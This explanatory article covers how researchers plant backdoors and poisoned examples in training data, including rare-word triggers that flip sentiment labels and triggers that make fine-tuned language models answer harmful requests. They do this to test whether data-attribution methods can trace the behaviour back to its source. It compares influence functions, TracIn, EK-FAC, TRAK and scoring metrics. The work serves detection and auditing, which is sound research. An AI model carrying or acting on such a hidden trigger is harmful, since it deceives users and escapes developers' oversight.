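# Tracing planted backdoors to poisoned training samples as a test of data attribution

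## What are planted backdoors and training data attribution?

Training data attribution is the attempt to trace a machine-learning model's behavior back to the training examples responsible for it. It is usually prompted by a fault. For example, if a language model gives bad medical advice, its developer may want to find the documents behind the answer in order to remove them or at least understand them. Several families of methods can rank the training examples most likely to be responsible. Checking that ranking is harder because nobody knows the right answers. For free-form text, a short list of right answers may not even exist. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) notes that a generated passage can combine facts, style and composition in a way that matches no single training example.

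To get around this, researchers plant a behaviour of their choice, usually a backdoor, in the training data. They record which examples carry it, train the model, and count how many of those examples an attribution method finds.

A model consists of numbers called parameters, billions of them in a large language model, and training sets their values using examples called training data. The loss measures how badly the model's output fits a given example. For a language model, the loss is high when the model assigns low probability to the words that actually come next. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, that show how the loss changes when each parameter increases slightly. Training uses the gradient to adjust the parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Language models are trained in two stages. Pretraining fits the model to a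 very large body of unlabelled text, and fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset suited to a particular task.

### Backdoors and planted examples

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, someone could plant a backdoor in a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They would add favourable reviews to its training data, each containing the same rare, meaningless word and labelled "negative". The trained model would still label ordinary reviews correctly, but it would label a glowing review negative if the review contained that word.

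Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, built the reverse case, in which the model classifies bad reviews as good. A sentence calling a film "lifeless" scored 0.10% for positive sentiment, and 100% when the letters "cf" were added. In their best setting, the trigger flipped every negative review, while accuracy on ordinary reviews was 93.1%, against 92.9% for an untouched model. They produced this behaviour by a different route, tampering with pretrained parameters that a victim would later fine-tune. They chose rare words as triggers because a common word such as "the" would set off the behaviour in unrelated text, where people would notice it, and later fine-tuning would probably overwrite its effect. Rarity also matters for attribution, because if the trigger occurs almost nowhere else in the data, the model can hardly have learned its meaning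 from anything but the planted examples.

Data poisoning is the general term for tampering with training data, and many papers call the planted examples "poisons". In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) distinguish attacks that alter only the training data from backdoor attacks, which also require the trigger to be in the input when the model is used.

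A planted example typically differs from a clean one in its input and its desired output. In *Delta-Influence* (2024), a planted example is an image from one class with a small patch added and the label of another class. In the language-model test in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), 250 of 5,000 instruction-and-response pairs had a short token at the start of the instruction and a response with altered sentiment. Everything else is ordinary, so planted and clean examples look very similar.

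Neither difference is a reliable sign of poisoning by itself. Goldblum and colleagues describe "clean-label" poisoning, in which the altered images still look correctly labelled. A trigger can also appear in harmless examples. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters, on science questions in which a trigger led to a wrong answer only in certain contexts. Other examples had the same trigger in different contexts and the correct answer. A method that only searched for the trigger would flag these harmless examples along with the planted ones. The model learned the distinction fairly well, giving the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of the prompts that should set it off and keeping an accuracy of about 94% on the controls.

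### Leave-one-out retraining

A query is an input together with the output whose origin someone wants to trace. For the film-review backdoor, the query is a favourable review containing the rare word, plus the answer "negative". An attribution method scores every training example by how responsible it is for that output.

Responsibility here has a natural counterfactual meaning: how would the model have behaved without the example? Leave-one-out retraining settles the matter by doing the experiment. Train on all n examples and note the loss on the query. Delete one example z, train again from scratch with the same settings, and note the loss again. The score is the difference:

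score(z, q) = L(q, model trained without z) − L(q, model trained on everything)

A large positive value means that the answer became much less likely when z was removed. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), Cook and Weisberg described this method in 1982 as case deletion diagnostics. The early work concerned outliers in linear regression, where refitting the model takes very little computation.

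Scoring a whole training set of n examples this way takes n + 1 training runs. A fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples would need 5,001 runs, which is burdensome but possible. The method is infeasible for a pretraining corpus, since almost no one outside industry can do even one pretraining run.

Leave-one-out scores, the supposed gold standard, would be noisy even with enough computing power to retrain the model without each example in turn. Two runs on identical data give different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random, and the effect of deleting one example can easily be smaller than that difference. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise, but halving the error takes four times as many runs. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) ran the full calculation on 1,000 images of handwritten zeros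 and ones. Between networks that differed only in their starting parameters, the leave-one-out scores had an average correlation of just 0.04.

Another problem is that planted examples are highly redundant. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) planted a backdoor in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and retrained on random subsets of the data. Dropping up to half of all the images had no effect on the planted prediction. Each planted image therefore has a leave-one-out score close to zero, even though the planted images together cause the behaviour. Lin and colleagues instead average an example's effect over random subsets of many sizes, including small ones in which it is not redundant, but this again requires training many models.

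### The influence function

An influence function uses a single trained model to estimate how the loss on the query would change if one training example were given slightly more weight, rather than deleted. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, and Koh and Liang (2017) brought it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The derivation takes four steps.

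1. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss R(θ) over all n examples. Call the result θ₀. At a minimum the ground is level, so the gradient is zero: ∇R(θ₀) = 0.

2. Give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that the quantity to minimise becomes R(θ) + ε L(z, θ). The minimum shifts to a nearby point θ₀ + Δ, where the ground is again level: ∇R(θ₀ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ₀ + Δ) = 0.

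3. Because Δ is small, approximate the gradients at the new point by their values at the old one plus a correction for curvature. The first gradient becomes ∇R(θ₀) + HΔ, where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of R. Since ∇R(θ₀) is zero, and products of ε and Δ are too small to matter, what remains is HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ₀) = 0. Hence Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀). That is how the parameters move.

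4. A small move Δ changes the loss on the query q by the query's gradient times Δ. Divide by ε to get the change per unit of extra weight.

The result is the influence of z on q:

I(z, q) = −∇L(q, θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

The rightmost factor is the training gradient, which gives the direction and strength of z's pull on the parameters. An example that the model already fits perfectly has a gradient near zero and so gets a score near zero, regardless of how much it affected the model earlier in training.

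The inverse Hessian in the middle converts that pull into a change in the parameters. The same pull barely moves them where the average loss curves steeply, because any shift there would greatly increase the loss on the other training examples, but it moves them a long way where the loss is flat. Koh and Liang left this factor out when calculating influence for a simple model that tells handwritten ones from sevens. Every training image of a seven then appeared to help the model recognise a test seven, though many of them actually hurt.

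The first factor, the query gradient, measures how much that movement affects the query's output. Two examples may shift the parameters equally far, but only one may shift them in a direction that changes the output.

In a toy example, the model is a single number θ fitted to the data points 1, 2, 3 and 10, with loss ½(θ − z)² for each point z. The best θ is their mean, 4, and the Hessian is 1. If the query is the value 9, its gradient is 4 − 9 = −5. The training gradient of the point 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so its influence is −(−5)(−6) = −30, which means that giving it more weight lowers the loss on the query. The point 1 has gradient 3 and influence +15, so giving it more weight raises that loss.

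Removing a point is the same as changing its weight by −1/n, so the formula predicts that deleting the 10 will raise the query's loss by 30/4 = 7.5. Actually deleting it moves the mean to 2 and raises the loss by 12. The prediction has the right sign and roughly the right size, but it is too low because the formula is accurate only for small changes in weight, and deleting the 10 removes a quarter of the data.

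The sign of an influence score is often confusing. With the minus sign in the formula, an example that supports the query has a negative influence, so a planted example should have a strongly negative score. Many papers reverse this so that the examples most responsible for the prediction rank first. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, drop the minus because they define influence by removal. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to text, a positive score likewise means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd's terms for the two kinds of example, proponents and opponents, are less likely to be misread than plus and minus.

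Koh and Liang compared the estimate with actual retraining. On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes agreed closely. On a small neural network of 2,616 parameters whose training had not fully converged, the correlation between them was 0.86.

The Hessian's number of entries is the square of the number of parameters, or about 6 × 10¹⁹ for an eight-billion-parameter model. A matrix that large can't be stored or inverted, so researchers use approximations. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used one called EK-FAC to reach models of 52 billion parameters. The product of the query gradient and the inverse Hessian is the same for every training example, so this heavy computation is needed only once per query.

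The theory itself fits neural networks badly. Step 1 assumes that training ended at a minimum, and step 3 assumes that the loss curves upwards around it in every direction. Developers normally stop training before reaching a minimum, and large networks have many directions in which the loss is flat or curves downwards. The standard fix is to add a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian so that the inverse exists. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the modified formula no longer approximates retraining. It estimates how the parameters would shift to accommodate the example while keeping both the parameters and the model's outputs close to what they are now.

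Li and colleagues generalise this complaint. They argue that any influence score depends on the behaviour being measured, the hypothetical change to the training data, and the process that turns this change into a new model. On a small problem where they could calculate everything accurately, the ranking from the inverse Hessian was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking from a single gradient step on each example. Two methods can therefore produce unrelated rankings even when both are calculated correctly, so more accurate calculation will not show which one finds the documents a developer is looking for.

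### Recorded examples as an answer sheet

Karthikeyan and Søgaard concluded that if leave-one-out scores are too unstable to serve as the standard, another standard is needed. They also rejected a common sanity check, that when a query is identical to a training example, that example should be the most influential, because a different example close to the boundary between two classes may matter more. They proposed marking 100 images of zeros with a trigger, relabeling them as ones, and training a network. When the network then classifies a marked zero as a one, the planted images, which the experimenter can identify, should be more influential than the clean ones.

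Planted backdoors are useful for testing data attribution because the ground truth is a list of the planted examples, recorded when the data is constructed, and requires no estimate of influence. Researchers can use the same list to test every attribution method. They can also check whether the planted examples cause the backdoor by training a model without them and seeing if the backdoor is absent.

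The list of training examples that cause an ordinary behaviour is much less certain than the list for a planted backdoor. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models with and without the sentences that contain particular grammatical constructions and facts. They found that influential examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact in question. Models also learn from indirect evidence, and there is little of it for a meaningless trigger.

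The list of planted examples is still a crude standard for scoring attribution methods, because it doesn't show how much each example contributed to the behaviour. Clean examples can also contribute substantially. In the film-review case, ordinary bad reviews teach the model what the label "negative" means, so a method that ranks some of them highly may be correct but still gets a lower score.

Tests of this kind began with simple classifiers. In 2017, Koh and Liang used a version without triggers. They flipped the labels of 10% of the messages in a spam dataset and measured how quickly an inspector guided by influence scores would find the mislabeled messages. Karthikeyan and Søgaard later used images of digits, Lin and colleagues used photographs, and *Delta-Influence* still used images in 2024. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* and Li and colleagues then applied the test to language models, planting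 their examples in the fine-tuning data.

The move from classifiers to language models changed the query as well as the scale. A classifier's query loss measures how well the model predicts a single label, but a language model's is usually averaged over every token in the response, even though the planted behaviour may lie in only one of them. In Li and colleagues' science questions, the response included an explanation as well as the answer, and every gradient-based method they tried ranked the planted examples better when the query measured only the answer.

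## How does a planted backdoor become a test, and how is it scored?

The test starts with ordinary training data. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, the researchers drew 5,000 pairs at random from a public collection, altered 250 of them and recorded which ones. They then fine-tuned three open language models of seven or eight billion parameters on the mixture.

Next they checked that the models had learned the backdoor. When they added the trigger to 1,000 instructions held back from training, 99.2% to 99.5% of the responses showed the planted behaviour. They also fine-tuned control copies of the models on clean data only, and these showed the behaviour 0% of the time when given the same trigger. The controls were needed because the models might have behaved that way even before the backdoor was planted.

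When the same researchers planted false facts instead of a backdoor, swapping silver for sodium or Canada for Korea, the models repeated the errors on only 78% to 87% of related questions. A tester has to set aside the questions that the model still answers correctly, because those answers contain no planted error to trace.

The model should also behave normally when the trigger is absent. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) checked this on CIFAR-10 photographs in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*. They gave each of the ten classes its own small trigger pattern, added it to 50 images of that class, and relabelled those images as the next class. The triggers worked almost every time, and accuracy on unmarked photographs stayed the same.

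Each triggered input, together with the planted output, then serves as a query. The researcher sorts the training examples by attribution score and marks each one as planted or clean according to the record.

The result depends on how the test is set up and scored. Tailor and colleagues planted 500 images, but for each query they counted only the 50 with that query's trigger as correct. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples, with no trigger, into 10,000 harmless conversations. Their queries were unsafe responses from the same source datasets, because the trained model's own responses were noisier and made the planted examples harder to find. They averaged each training example's score over 10 to 30 queries. Someone investigating a single bad output from a deployed model has to use the model's own response as the query and has no other queries to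 average over.

### Precision, recall and ranking measures

Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, 100 of them planted. The researcher flags the 100 top-ranked examples and finds 80 of them in the record of planted examples.

Recall is the share of all planted examples that the method found, here 80 of 100. Precision is the share of flagged examples that appear on the record, also 80 of 100. The two agree only because the researcher flagged exactly as many examples as there were planted ones. Flagging more raises recall and usually lowers precision, as these invented results for a single ranking show:

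| Examples flagged | Planted ones among them | Precision | Recall | Recall of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47 | 94% | 47% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 80 | 80% | 80% | 1% |
| 400 | 92 | 23% | 92% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Plain accuracy is useless here because a method that flags nothing classifies 9,900 of the 10,000 examples correctly, which is 99%. The false positive rate can also mislead. In the second row, the researcher wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the clean examples (20 of 9,900), but those 20 make up a fifth of all the flagged examples.

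Precision at k is the fraction of the k top-ranked examples that were planted. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* reports it for k = 10, 50, 100 and 250. With 250 planted examples, perfect precision at 10 guarantees a recall of only 4%, while precision at 250 equals recall. The largest k is therefore the most useful for anyone who wants to remove the planted data.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids the choice of k. The researcher moves the cut-off down the ranking one example at a time, plots precision against recall, and measures the area under the curve. A common way to calculate it is to average the precision at each planted example's rank. For example, if three planted examples are at ranks 1, 2 and 5, the precisions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, and their average is 0.87. If the examples were at ranks 3, 4 and 5 instead, the average would be 0.48, even though precision at 5 and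 recall at 5 would be the same. Some papers, including *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, cut the curve off at a fixed depth, and a truncated area is not comparable with a full one.

Mean reciprocal rank depends only on the highest-ranked planted example. A query scores 1 if that example is at rank 1, 1/2 at rank 2 and 1/10 at rank 10, and the researcher averages these scores over all queries. The measure suits someone who needs a single lead, but it doesn't show how many of the other planted examples the method found. In Tailor and colleagues' test, an influence function based on EK-FAC had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.504 but a recall at 50 of just 0.058, which means it often ranked one planted image near the top but found only about three of the 50.

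Karthikeyan and Søgaard, who proposed the test, compared the average influence of the planted images with the average for clean images of each class, rather than using a ranking measure. This shows whether planted images score higher on average, but a few very high scores can raise that average even when most planted images have scores similar to those of clean ones.

### Chance levels

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a random ranking would score. On average, its precision equals the planted share of the data, and its recall equals the share of the data that the researcher flags. In the last row of the table, the researcher flags all the data, so even a random ranking would reach 100% recall. The AUPRC of a random ranking is close to the planted share.

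Mean reciprocal rank has a higher chance level than one might expect. If a share p of a large dataset is planted, the first planted example in a random ranking falls at rank r with probability p(1 − p)^(r−1). Multiplying by 1/r and adding up over all ranks gives

chance level = p ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

At p = 1% this is about 0.047, nearly five times the planted share. Tailor and colleagues measured 0.045 for a random ranking, and a recall at 50 of 0.011. Both values are consistent with searching only the roughly 5,000 images that share the query's label, 50 of which count as correct. In a search through all 50,000 training images, chance recall at 50 would have been 0.001. Narrowing the pool therefore raises a random ranking's recall at 50 about tenfold, so a comparison between two papers has to account for pool size.

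How good a given recall is depends on the share of examples that are planted. Suppose recall is 65% and the researcher again flags as many examples as there are planted ones. If half of the 10,000 examples are planted, the method finds 3,250 of 5,000, while a random ranking finds about 2,500. A random ranking would almost never find more than 2,600, so the method's result is very unlikely to be luck, but it is only 1.3 times as good as chance. If 1% of the examples are planted, the method finds 65 of 100, while a random ranking finds about one.

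Deleting everything flagged also has different effects in the two datasets. In the half-planted dataset, it leaves 5,000 examples, of which 1,750 are planted, so the planted share falls only from 50% to 35%. In the 1% dataset, it leaves 9,900 examples, of which 35 are planted, so the share falls from 1% to about 0.35%.

### Are the planted examples really responsible?

The marking treats every planted example as responsible for the behaviour and every clean example as not responsible. Both are approximations.

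The main difficulty with the planted examples is that they are redundant. Removing one has little effect while near-identical ones remain, so each has a leave-one-out score near zero. A method that calculated leave-one-out influence perfectly could therefore do no better than chance on the test.

Recovery of planted examples favours methods that credit an example for a behaviour even when other examples produce the same behaviour, so it does not measure how accurately a method estimates leave-one-out influence. This preference is sensible for someone cleaning a dataset, because if only some of the examples are removed, the model can still learn the behaviour from those that remain.

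The number of documents that state a planted fact can decide whether an attribution method passes. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, for example that a made-up function always returns a made-up token. Because the facts were invented, the model could only have learned them from the documents that stated them. For a fact with N documents, they measured recall as the share of those documents that appeared among the N top-ranked ones. With 50 facts, a random ranking would give 2% recall for any N. As N rose from 1 to 50, recall for TRAK, a method that compares compressed gradients, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Changing how the scores were calculated brought several other gradient-based methods close to perfect recall, so the extra documents were still relevant.

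Clean examples can contribute too, as the ordinary bad reviews did in the film-review case. In some runs, Yu and colleagues added distractors, which are documents with the same wording as the queries but about an unrelated function. These could well teach the model how to complete a sentence of that form, though they can't teach it the answer.

A bigger problem arises when the model already tends to produce the planted behaviour without the planted examples. Jiao and colleagues used another model to rate how harmful the responses were. On one set of prompts, an eight-billion-parameter model's responses got the most harmful rating 86% of the time after training on data that included unsafe examples, and 62% of the time after training on harmless data alone. If every prompt that produced such a response after harmless training also produced one after training with the unsafe examples, about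 72% of the unsafe responses would have occurred without the planted examples. On another set of prompts the two rates were 60% and 56%, so the planted examples made little difference.

Backdoors with a meaningless trigger mostly avoid this, as the controls with a 0% trigger rate show. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, the corresponding control for harmful responses without a trigger reached 11.4% on one of the three models. A tester can deal with the problem by keeping only the queries on which the model with planted data shows the behaviour and the control does not. Sindlinger and colleagues filtered their queries this way when they studied grammar and facts. The filtering requires training the control and running it on every query.

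The test also requires a triggered output to start from. The experimenter knows the trigger and can produce such outputs on demand, but a developer who doesn't know it may never see the behaviour and so have nothing to trace. Even perfect recall shows only that a method can trace the behaviour to its source once someone has observed it.

### Comparison with retraining

Other tests compare attribution scores with what happens when the training data changes. The most direct one checks whether the scores agree with the results of leave-one-out retraining. This retraining is noisy and takes a lot of compute, but it measures the size and direction of each example's effect, which a list of planted examples cannot show. It also works for ordinary outputs, where there is no such list.

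The most common yardstick of this kind is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced. It tests whether attribution scores predict the effect of removing many examples at once:

1. Draw m random subsets of the training data, S₁ to Sₘ, each containing the same fraction of it, such as half.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query, f(S).
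3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. This sum, g(S), is the method's prediction.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the outputs, which is the correlation between their rank orders.

The score is 1 if ranking the subsets by prediction puts them in the same order as ranking them by output, and around 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The researcher then averages the scores over queries.

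According to Park and colleagues, evaluating attribution by retraining takes 100 to 500 trained models. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for attribution, retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 400 times. Even a few retrainings may be impractical for a large modern model, whereas a planted backdoor test needs one model and one control.

Random variation between training runs also lowers the score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) calculated the size of this effect in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. Let λ be the variance from retraining on the same subset, divided by the variance from changing the subset. With R retrainings per subset, the ordinary correlation is divided by √(1 + λ/R). On CIFAR-10 they estimated a typical λ of 3.43, so a perfect method would score about 0.48 with one retraining per subset and 0.77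 with five. They correct for this by estimating λ from as few as two retrainings per subset. The correction reproduced the usual five-retraining score with two to five times fewer retrainings in total.

Adding up individual scores can also miss the joint effects of training examples. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), one model's direct predictions of retraining outcomes had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the actual outcomes, but its LDS, which allows only sums of individual scores, was 0.386. Sums work best when little data is removed. *MAGIC* (2025) achieved an LDS near 1.0 when 1% of the training data was dropped, while rival methods often stayed below 0.4. Its score declined when 20% was dropped.

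A planted backdoor is almost a worst case for LDS. A random half of the data contains about 50 of 100 planted examples, and the probability that it contains none is around 10⁻³⁰. Lin and colleagues found that dropping up to half of the images left the planted prediction intact, so the outputs would barely vary between subsets, and most of that variation would be noise. A method could rank all 100 planted examples first and still get an LDS near zero.

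A method can also do well on a counterfactual test of ordinary predictions but fail to recover planted examples. Tailor and colleagues removed the images that each method ranked highest for ordinary CIFAR-10 predictions, retrained, and counted how many predictions became wrong. TRAK came very close to the best methods. In their backdoor test on the same dataset, with the same type of network, its recall at 50 was 0.009, no better than random. Park and colleagues had warned that tests built on a particular task, such as finding mislabelled data, may depend too much on the details of that task. TRAK's recall also fell sharply as Yu and colleagues added copies of each fact, which supports that warning.

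Another option, used by Sindlinger and colleagues, is to withhold examples of a property that occurs naturally in the data and check whether the scores point to those examples. This tests attribution on the varied wording and partial evidence found in real text, which a planted trigger lacks. However, the model often still has the property without the withheld examples. Withholding the sentences that supported a set of facts lowered accuracy on those facts only from 18.8% to 15.1%, so the withheld sentences were not a complete list of sources for most of the facts that the model knew.

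## How often do gradient-based influence methods find the planted examples?

Standard gradient-based methods usually find few of the planted examples. In Tailor and colleagues' test on photographs, the best of them ranked about three of the 50 planted images in its top 50. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) planted several triggers at once in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, and recall was often close to chance. But all these methods simplify the influence function, so the low recall could come from the simplifications rather than from influence itself.

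### How the estimators approximate influence

The simplest estimator leaves out the inverse Hessian and multiplies the two gradients together:

score(z, q) = ∇L(q, θ₀) · ∇L(z, θ₀)

Grad-Dot, also called a Hessian-free score, is the dot product of the loss gradients for a training example z and the query. It is high when a training step on z would also lower the loss on the query, so researchers treat a high score as a sign that z is responsible. Leaving out the Hessian amounts to assuming that the loss curves equally in every direction. A variant called Grad-Cos divides the score by the lengths of both gradients, so only their directions affect the result.

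TracIn applies the same product throughout training. A training step on z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the step size, and so lowers the query's loss by roughly η∇L(q) · ∇L(z). TracIn adds up these reductions over saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

TracIn(z, q) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(q, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ)

TracIn doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. It can also detect the influence of an example that the model learned early, whose gradient has since shrunk to almost zero. However, it requires checkpoints saved during training, and it doesn't account for how later training steps can amplify or undo an earlier one. With only the final checkpoint, as in Tailor and colleagues' test, TracIn is the same as Grad-Dot.

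LiSSA keeps the Hessian in the calculation and approximates its inverse step by step. It uses the geometric series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, which also works for suitably scaled matrices. Each new term requires multiplying the Hessian by a vector, which a computer can do without writing out the full matrix.

LiSSA's series converges quickly where the loss curves steeply and slowly where it is nearly flat. If the curvature a is 0.5, ten terms give 1.998, close to the correct inverse of 2. If a is 0.01, ten terms give only 9.6, and the correct inverse is 100. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that LiSSA can need thousands of steps on a neural network, repeated for each query. They show that stopping after J steps of size α has about the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the Hessian's diagonal. This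 distorts the nearly flat directions most, and in their experiments those directions were essential for good influence estimates.

The Hessian is an average of matrices, one for each training example. DataInf inverts each matrix before averaging, because a short formula gives each inverse. The result can be far from the inverse of the average. For example, curvatures of 0.1 and 1.9 average 1, whose inverse is also 1, but their inverses average about 5.3.

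EK-FAC replaces the Hessian with a matrix that is much easier to invert. It ignores the curvature of the network itself and keeps only the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's output. It also ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, it assumes that the inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at the outputs, so two small matrices can replace one large one. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million parameters, so its full curvature matrix has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. The two small matrices have about 17 million entries each.

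EK-FAC then corrects the amount of curvature along each direction of the simplified matrix, but not the directions themselves. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) bounds the remaining error using only those amounts, but assumes that the directions are right. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) found that the directions became less accurate as networks got deeper. EK-FAC gives a single fixed answer, so more computation doesn't improve it, whereas LiSSA gets closer to the right answer with every step.

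TRAK treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters and compresses every gradient with a random projection. In Tailor and colleagues' test, the projection reduced each gradient to 4,096 numbers, so the matrix to invert had only 4,096 rows. The projection roughly preserves the dot products between gradients but blurs small differences. In its original form, TRAK also averages over several trained models to reduce noise, which multiplies the computation required.

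*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ranks EK-FAC as the most faithful of these approximations to the influence function, followed by TRAK and then plain gradient similarity. The tests on images show that a more faithful approximation doesn't necessarily recover more planted examples.

### Tests on images

Karthikeyan and Søgaard trained 20 networks on their handwritten zeros and ones, including the 100 zeros with a trigger, and averaged each method's scores over the networks. They repeated this with about 800 images of A and B from CoMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters. On the digits, every method gave the planted images higher average scores than the clean ones. On the letters, only Grad-Cos and two versions of TracIn did. Influence functions, Grad-Dot and representer point selection, which uses only the network's last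 layer, failed.

The networks were small enough for the researchers to invert the Hessian exactly, so a crude approximation of its inverse can't explain the influence function's failure here. The scores were still extremely unstable. Between two networks trained on the digits from different starting parameters, influence scores had an average correlation of 0.02, compared with 0.78 for TracIn and 0.96 for Grad-Cos. Averaging the scores over 20 networks didn't help, since the averages from two separate sets of 20 had a correlation of only 0.005. Small changes in the constant added to the Hessian's diagonal also changed the scores a lot.

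However, stable scores are not always accurate. On the letters, the averaged scores from representer point selection correlated at 0.94 between the two sets of networks, but the method failed to pick out the planted images.

The result also depends on how well the model has learned the backdoor. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, planted triggers in 10% of the training images and trained support vector machines, which are much simpler than neural networks. They displayed the seven most influential training images for a randomly chosen test image from each of three datasets. Many of the seven had the trigger when the classifier could fit a complicated boundary between the classes, but not when it was forced to fit a simple one. A random choice of seven would include 0.7 planted images on average.

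These few illustrations don't measure recall, but the explanation is plausible. Cinà and colleagues found settings in which a classifier was accurate on ordinary images and mostly ignored the trigger. An influence method that ranks planted images low for such a classifier may well be right. Cinà and colleagues also measured how quickly a model learns a backdoor, using a gradient closely related to influence functions. Earlier researchers had pointed out that this gradient is unstable for deep networks, so for those they instead retrained the network with the planted images given small weights and measured the change in loss.

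Tailor and colleagues' test avoids this problem, since their triggers worked almost every time. The network was a ResNet-9, a small convolutional network. These are the averages over 100 triggered queries, each with 50 planted images to find:

| Method | Recall at 50 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.010 | 0.217 |
| TRAK | 0.009 | 0.189 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.058 | 0.504 |
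| Representation similarity | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| InfoGain | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| InfoLoss | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Grad-Dot and TRAK had no more recall than a random ranking, though their reciprocal ranks were four to five times higher. They often ranked one planted image fairly high and missed nearly all the rest. Using curvature helped a little. EK-FAC, which uses it, had almost six times the recall of Grad-Dot. TRAK might have done better if Tailor and colleagues had averaged over several models, as its designers intended.

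Tailor and colleagues' own methods, InfoLoss and InfoGain, also use gradients. InfoLoss measures how much more uncertain the model's output on the query would be without some training examples. InfoGain measures how much uncertainty would disappear if the model learned from only those examples. Both methods calculate uncertainty with a simpler statistical model, a Gaussian process, built from the gradients of the network's output rather than of its loss. They choose examples one at a time, accounting for what the earlier choices already explain.

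Their near-perfect recall shows that the gradients in this network contained enough information to find the planted images. The difference probably comes from the loss. An example's loss gradient is its output gradient multiplied by the model's error on it. The model had learned the planted examples well, so its error on them was close to zero. InfoLoss ignores the error, and for a single example its score resembles an influence score corrected for gradient size.

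### One, three and five triggers in a language model

Li and colleagues ran the test on instruction-trained versions of two open language models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned both models with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added alongside them. With their settings, LoRA trained about two million parameters for Llama-2-7B, compared with the model's seven billion. Training ran for up to ten passes over the data and stopped early if the loss on held-out examples kept rising.

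The data consisted of harmful requests, and the planned response was a refusal unless the request ended with a trigger, in which case it was a harmful answer. The researchers made three datasets, with one, three and five different triggers, and counted a training example as correct only if it had the same trigger as the query. For each query they flagged as many examples as each trigger had in the dataset, so recall and precision are equal.

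The reported results don't include chance levels, but these can be calculated from the group sizes. Each group had 350 examples, split six to one between training and testing, so 300 were for training. If every dataset also had an equally large group without a trigger, as the description of the data suggests, the training sets contained 600, 1,200 and 1,800 examples. A random ranking would then have a recall of 50%, 25% and 17%, respectively.

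| Recall (%) | Llama-2, 1 trigger | 3 triggers | 5 triggers | Mistral, 1 trigger | 3 triggers | 5 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking (inferred) | 50 | 25 | 17 | 50 | 25 | 17 |
| Grad-Dot | 73.0 | 21.4 | 24.8 | 73.3 | 28.2 | 19.2 |
| LiSSA | 73.1 | 24.1 | 24.9 | 73.2 | 28.3 | 19.3 |
| DataInf | 76.0 | 35.4 | 26.9 | 78.9 | 27.6 | 18.4 |
| Representation similarity | 99.9 | 99.1 | 91.3 | 98.3 | 94.6 | 88.9 |

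On Llama-2, DataInf's recall fell from 76% with one trigger to 35% with three and 27% with five, but the recall expected from a random ranking fell almost as fast. DataInf did about one and a half times as well as chance in all three datasets. On Mistral, its recall fell from 1.6 times chance with one trigger to 1.1 times with three or five. Grad-Dot did slightly worse than chance on Llama-2 with three triggers.

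The 76% is also less impressive than it looks, because with one trigger, half the training examples were planted and a method only had to tell harmful answers from refusals. Deleting the 300 examples that DataInf flagged would have removed 228 planted examples and 72 clean ones, leaving 72 planted examples among the remaining 300.

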